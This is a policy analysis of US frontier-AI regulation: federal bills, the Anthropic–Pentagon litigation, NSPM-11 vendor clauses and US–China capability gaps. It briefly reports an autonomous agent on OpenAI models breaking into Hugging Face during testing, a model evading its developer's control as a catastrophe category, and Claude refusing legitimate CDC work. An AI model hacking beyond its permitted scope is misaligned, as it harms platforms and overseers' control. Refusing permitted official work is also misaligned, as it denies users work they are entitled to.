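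Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that this would give a civilian body the leading role that Trump gave to the NSA. Congress would first have to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and access to secure computers.

CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not stop its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since a slow agency could otherwise hold up a harmless product for months. But under this rule, a president who disliked testing could defeat the law by understaffing CAISI.

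The proposal also depends on measurements that do not yet exist. OpenAI wants regular checks on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and says this could be the defining safety challenge of the next decade. But OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards it. Congress could require companies to report what they know, but a legal limit would have to wait for better ways to measure that progress. The proposal calls for "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules and leaves the size of any penalty to Congress.

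### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would impose more duties on larger developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The revenue and spending figures in the table cover the previous three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it.

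| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
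| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its precautions continuously |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) focuses on catastrophes, meaning single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the bill counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the computing threshold by splitting the work into stages.

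The US attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of each violation, and so could state attorneys general who signed up to receive developers' reports. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the verifiers. A president opposed to the law could tell that official and the Justice Department to do as little as possible, but those state attorneys general could still sue because they don't answer to the president.

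The verification organisation would report to the company and the government at least every six months. It would assess whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk. This standard is awkward because a company could argue that a model likely to cure diseases justified a substantial chance of disaster, and the verifier would have to put a value on both.

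The verifier's recommendations are also weaker than they seem. The company must answer them within 14 days, and the verifier must then say whether the answer is adequate. The section sets a fine for a company that fails to respond, but none for one that responds by rejecting the advice. The under secretary's rules might fill that gap.

In the worst cases, the secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, including one used only internally. A verifier that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would last up to 45 days, and the company would have ten days to request a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A 90-day final order could follow, and renewing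 it would require fresh findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and someone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. No federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, a defect that would grow with time. The sponsors probably wanted to keep small companies exempt as computing became cheaper. But better training methods also let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, and only Congress could bring models below the threshold back under the law.

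*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, notes another gap in the bill, which dropped the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. An engineer could report an incident in confidence, but if the employer found out, the bill would not stop it from firing the engineer.

### Who backs the bill, and who might block it

The FRONTIER Act has qualified outside support. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" than the earlier draft but said important issues remained. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought it worth pursuing, partly because outside evaluation would build expertise. The sponsors have promoted it as help for industry as well as protection for the public. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced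 AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard".

That promise caused the main dispute. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its targets include the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set terms for their own purchases. The earlier draft had a broader, three-year restriction, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but worse than nothing as written, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

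On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill that would override only weaker state laws, making the federal rules a minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. The narrower override makes the bill safer for states but less attractive to industry, because companies that accept federal duties in exchange for one national rulebook would still face stricter rules in some states.

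By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors will have to introduce it again unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

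Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A law therefore needs either Trump's consent or many Republicans voting to override him. Public opinion has made both more likely. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64 percent of Americans thought AI had developed too fast.

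### Shutdowns, licences and bans

Other proposals range from an emergency switch to a ban on the most advanced systems:

| Proposal | What it would require | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Keep the ability to shut a system down; report incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In a House committee since July 2026 |
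| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Take part in a federal testing programme before deployment | Energy Department; at least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Release no superintelligence; pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | A new federal agency would protect the public from AI risks | In both chambers since September 2026 |
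| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Create a process for testing and verifying models | NIST would lead it | Part of a July 2026 policy framework |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Build no model capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Criminal penalties, including for some company employees | Planned |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a gap in the first of these bills. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report,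 because it covers loss of control over a model that a company uses only internally.

Hawley's bill goes further than OpenAI's proposal because a developer that refused the government's tests could not lawfully deploy its system. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists one co-sponsor from each party. The Sanders and Casar bill would bind developers most tightly, but enforcing it would require a workable definition of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. Some existing models can do both, so a court could have trouble deciding whether the ban applied only to future systems.

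### Whether existing law is enough

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson prefers to enforce existing laws. Laws against negligence, fraud, computer crime and unfair business practices predate language models, and courts can apply them to actual events rather than predicted ones. Ferguson has also warned that companies could use safety fears to win rules that work as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

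Ferguson helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, along with Jay Clayton; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. One of the force's tasks is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Crowell & Moring note that it is supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Its report, due in early 2027, could recommend prosecutions, new guidance or even legislation, but the recommendations would not bind companies.

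The FTC's investigation has more immediate force because companies must answer its subpoenas. It followed a wave of breaches by AI agents and concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC could treat a broken public promise about testing as deception without a new statute.

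The investigation also shows the limits of this approach. The ban on deception punishes false statements, so a cautious lawyer might tell a company to promise less. The ban on unfair practices can apply to a company that promised nothing, but the FTC must show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. It must also show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. For a first offence under either ban, the FTC usually cannot collect a fine. It gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of that order.

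Lawsuits for damages have a different weakness, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer with $10 billion in assets might have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million, since bankruptcy would cancel the rest of the claim. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

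Some advocates have asked a court to act before any such disaster. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's unfair business practices laws to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

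The suit is the most ambitious test of the claim that existing law suffices, and it faces serious obstacles. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation could meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter the practice it opposed, which may help the nonprofits here. They would still need to persuade a judge to halt an industry because of harm that has not yet occurred. If they won, one court would have set national AI policy under a state business law, and people on both sides of this debate would probably prefer that Congress make that decision.

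### Cost, large firms and speed

Opponents of binding law often argue that it costs too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, almost entirely through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Because the estimate concerns the cost of having many state laws, it supports having one federal law better than it supports having none.

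The FRONTIER Act's costs would mostly fall on companies that can afford them. A developer would have to pay for a yearly audit only after spending $1 billion on AI in three years. Even if each audit cost $5 million, three audits would come to 1.5 percent of that $1 billion. Staff time, security work and legal advice would cost more than the audits, but nobody can estimate how much with any accuracy until the under secretary writes the rules.

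The fear that regulation would entrench large firms deserves more attention, especially when OpenAI is asking for regulation. Large companies already employ safety teams and lawyers, so a new duty costs them less, relative to their size, than it costs a smaller competitor. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by exempting start-ups below the computing threshold and placing the heaviest duties on companies with billions in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

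The verification system creates a different danger, because very large developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis and gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. The bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it removes one reason for them to check models carefully.

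Opponents also say that legal duties would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on, but the FRONTIER Act would cause little direct delay for most releases. A developer could publish its report on the day it released the model, and it wouldn't need approval to launch. OpenAI's compulsory evaluation could take longer, but it would have a legal deadline. An emergency order could stop a model for months. Supporters accept that delay because the alternative is releasing a model that officials have found to pose an imminent danger of catastrophe.

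A harder problem is that legislation takes effect slowly. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the under secretary would have until late August to write the main rules. Safety frameworks and audits would become compulsory in March 2028, and very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. Continuous verification might therefore not begin until the second half of 2028, and developers could have released several more generations of models by then. Supporters of a statute have good reason to keep voluntary testing going in the meantime, and to ask for incident reporting first, since the bill requires the government to set up a system for it within 180 days.

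## The case for limiting executive power over AI developers

Supporters of binding law want to restrain AI companies, but other critics worry more about restraining government officials. The federal government buys AI models, controls exports, investigates companies and prosecutes them, so a developer that turns down a "voluntary" request from one official may soon depend on a decision by another. These critics want officials to apply published criteria, to hear a company's side before acting against it, and to justify their decisions in court.

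The view has support across political lines. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a parallel case, employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

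### Requests that are hard to refuse

The Supreme Court considered when official pressure becomes coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). New York's financial regulator urged insurers to reconsider their ties to the gun lobby. She allegedly also offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that an official may criticise a group but may not threaten others with legal action to make them punish its speech. Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's tone, her power over the recipient, whether the recipient took her message as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

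The government's June 2026 request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 would meet some of these tests. Officials had great power over the company and had just restricted a competitor's models. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. A company that gives in quietly has little reason to sue, so courts may rarely hear such cases.

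Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, raised a related concern about order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing framework. He called the order "a step in the right direction" but objected to the NSA director's discretion over which models it covers and to the government's role in choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to them. He called the director's discretion a "dangerous precedent", according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*. In a statement to The Register, quoted in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he warned of "potential weaponization" against companies.

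Suppose two participating developers have equally capable models and the director classes only one model as covered. Its developer could spend 30 days in review while the other launched. Officials could also object to that developer's largest customers as trusted partners. Nobody has shown that the NSA has abused its discretion in this way, but a developer could hardly prove unfair treatment when the threshold is secret.

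### A contract with two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better test of these fears because it produced a detailed public record. Judge Rita Lin set out most of that record in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

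That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

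Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat treated Claude as indispensable, even though the first treated it as a danger. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

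At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

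Agencies obeyed Trump's post at once, although neither post looked like a formal directive. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude that day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending its use of Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

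### Why the Pentagon objected

The Pentagon's position rests on the principle of democratic control. Congress decides which surveillance and weapons are lawful, and voters can remove the politicians who command the armed forces but not a software company's chief executive. If a supplier can add its own prohibitions, a use that Congress has allowed depends on the supplier's conscience. Many people who share Amodei's concerns would object if another supplier refused to let its software help defend a particular ally.

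Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

The practical danger is that software might fail in combat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that, by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for permission. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro,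 the Venezuelan leader, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Testing cannot remove the danger entirely. If a model wrongly refused one in 10,000 relevant requests, testers who tried 1,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no wrongful refusals. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract might not remove Claude, because other contractors build it into their products.

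These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. They do not explain why the personnel office had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes army boots could not use it for accounting. The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle turned out to be wrong. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government offered no contrary evidence, and its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

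### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Both let officials exclude a supplier from certain government work, but Congress wrote them differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
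| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none before exclusion | Normally required first, except in urgent cases |
| Where a supplier sues | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
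| Outcome so far | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while a supplier challenging a decision under the older statute starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March 2026, one in San Francisco, where it is based, and one in Washington. The San Francisco suit also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

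### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The test she applied requires a company claiming retaliation to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

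On the first point, the government argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin replied that Anthropic had joined a public debate about how the state should use AI, and that the First Amendment protects such speech even when a contract is at stake. The government did not dispute the second point.

Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memorandum, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. It listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

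Lin did not believe the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years without anyone calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

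Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. When officials both damage a company's reputation and take away its right to compete for contracts, they must normally give it notice and a chance to reply first. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied that rule to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. Lin saw no emergency that justified denying Anthropic that chance, which it could have used to correct the Pentagon's mistake about remote access.

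She held that the statute's "adversary" who might "sabotage" or "subvert" a system acts covertly, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

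Anthropic lost one important claim. It cited the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that the company had not shown that he had exceeded his constitutional authority. She stopped agencies from carrying out the ban because of its motive and the lack of notice, so a president with lawful reasons and a fair procedure might be able to order something similar. She also did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or bar it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

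### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The Washington judges had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

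The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState reports that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic did so with "noble intentions", but thought the motive irrelevant under a statute covering "any person". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he did not reject Lin's reading of the older law, since Congress had used the narrower word "adversary" there.

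Katsas also found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. Claude had refused some government requests, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what it would do. A defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", he wrote, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The refusals are weak evidence about military systems because, according to Lin, they occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But they show that training can unintentionally make a model refuse legitimate official work.

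The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The Pentagon had not followed the act's procedures before excluding the company, but the majority considered this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She believed Congress had aimed the act at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

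The disagreement over the statute is about the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which follows a list of mostly hostile acts. Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it, which favours Henderson. Katsas gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises him for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after writing "an adversary", so Katsas could fairly infer that it wanted a broader law.

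His reading would cover all the leading developers, though, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and so "manipulate" their products in this sense. The secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but judges who defer to him on those points will rarely stop him. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argued that the designation lacked an "intelligible principle", the guidance that Congress must give when it delegates power. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935.

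The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about motive from much the same record, partly because they judged different acts. Lin considered the social media posts, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors together, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 act. But Lin also found evidence of retaliation in Michael's memorandum, so the difference in scope does not fully explain the disagreement.

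### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June, while both cases were pending. Two of its clauses turn the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic into policy for all suppliers. Both are orders to agencies, which impose the terms on companies through contracts.

The first, in section 2(c), requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their staff depend. They must also ensure that no company can "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers a supplier's ability to interfere, even if it never does so. This is a reasonable demand from anyone buying equipment for a war, and going by Lin's findings, Anthropic already met it for deployed models. It is less clear whether a model trained to refuse certain tasks would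 break the rule.

The second clause, section 3(b), requires agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The requirement also covers subcontracts. An agency can end a contract for default if the company failed to meet its obligations, and the company may then have to pay for a replacement. It can also end a contract for convenience, which requires no fault, but the agency usually has to pay for the work done so far. *Harden It or Ship It*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Ward & Berry, points out that the clause turns broad policy language into a potentially serious penalty.

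The breadth is a problem because section 2 mostly sets policy for agencies, not companies. One policy is to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay". An official could argue that a developer was acting inconsistently with this policy if it repeatedly held back models for safety tests. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, and it gives the company no hearing. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A company could dispute a termination for default under ordinary contract law, but could not rely on the memorandum to do so.

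### What the courts have settled

The Pentagon can choose its AI suppliers, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. Hegseth clearly could not forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other work. According to Mondaq, even after the Washington ruling, Lin's permanent injunction still blocked that order, the government-wide ban and the designation under the older statute. But the 2018 act alone lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, so the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

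The Washington ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

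If the ruling stands, its wider effect will matter more than its effect on Anthropic. Both civilian agencies and the Pentagon can use the 2018 act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use it against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. Neither court ruled on the clauses in NSPM-11.

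Neither case offers much protection against the quieter pressure that worries Londoño. Anthropic could prove retaliation in California partly because Trump and Hegseth had publicly announced their reasons. An official who stopped returning a developer's calls, or classed its next model as covered, would leave far less evidence. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders would not change how agencies choose or exclude suppliers. Congress could reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading by amending the 2018 act to require a hostile motive, which Lin found the older statute already requires.

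## How close the competition with China is and whether US policy changes it

How much testing or regulation the United States can impose without losing its lead over China depends partly on the size of that lead. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably about six months behind the best American ones, and Chinese AI chips were three to four years behind. The government's main legal tool for preserving these leads is export controls, which private companies must obey or face penalties.

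### How many months Chinese models trail

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most public estimates are shorter. They are usually based on the time between the release of an American model and the later release of a Chinese model of similar ability.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compares Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

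| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, by openness | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
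| Institute for Progress | Computing, algorithms, data and training environments in the two countries | About 6.5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | About 8 months |

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because of how they are calculated. Suppose American models scored 146 points in November and 150 in February, and a Chinese model scores 148 in July. The Chinese model is less than eight months behind, because it has passed the November score, but more than five months behind, because it has not reached the February one. A smooth line through the American scores gives a lag of about six and a half months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the smooth line because developers release models intermittently.

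The estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing. CAISI found that it was, the British institute found that Chinese models were catching up, and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed little change. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. DeepSeek described V4 as roughly equal to American models of early 2026, but CAISI, which used some unpublished questions, placed it closer to GPT-5, from August 2025. The unpublished questions make CAISI's estimate more credible, but CAISI is part of a government that has declared an AI race.

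Stanford University's AI Index put the gap much lower, at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The index uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. But voters comparing everyday answers may not notice differences that matter in long research tasks.

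The estimates in the table suggest a gap of six months, give or take two. This applies only to models that outsiders can test. Developers in either country may have stronger unreleased models, and new American models have come out since several of these studies.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

The hardware gap is much wider. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, its output would equal 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The Huawei figure is uncertain because Epoch based it on estimates of how much memory the company could make, buy, stockpile or smuggle, but even the end of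 Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei gives it only 6 percent.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The comparison covers performance on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger.

Individual data centres show a similar difference. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. The figure comes from a comparison by Ben Cottier of Epoch, as summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

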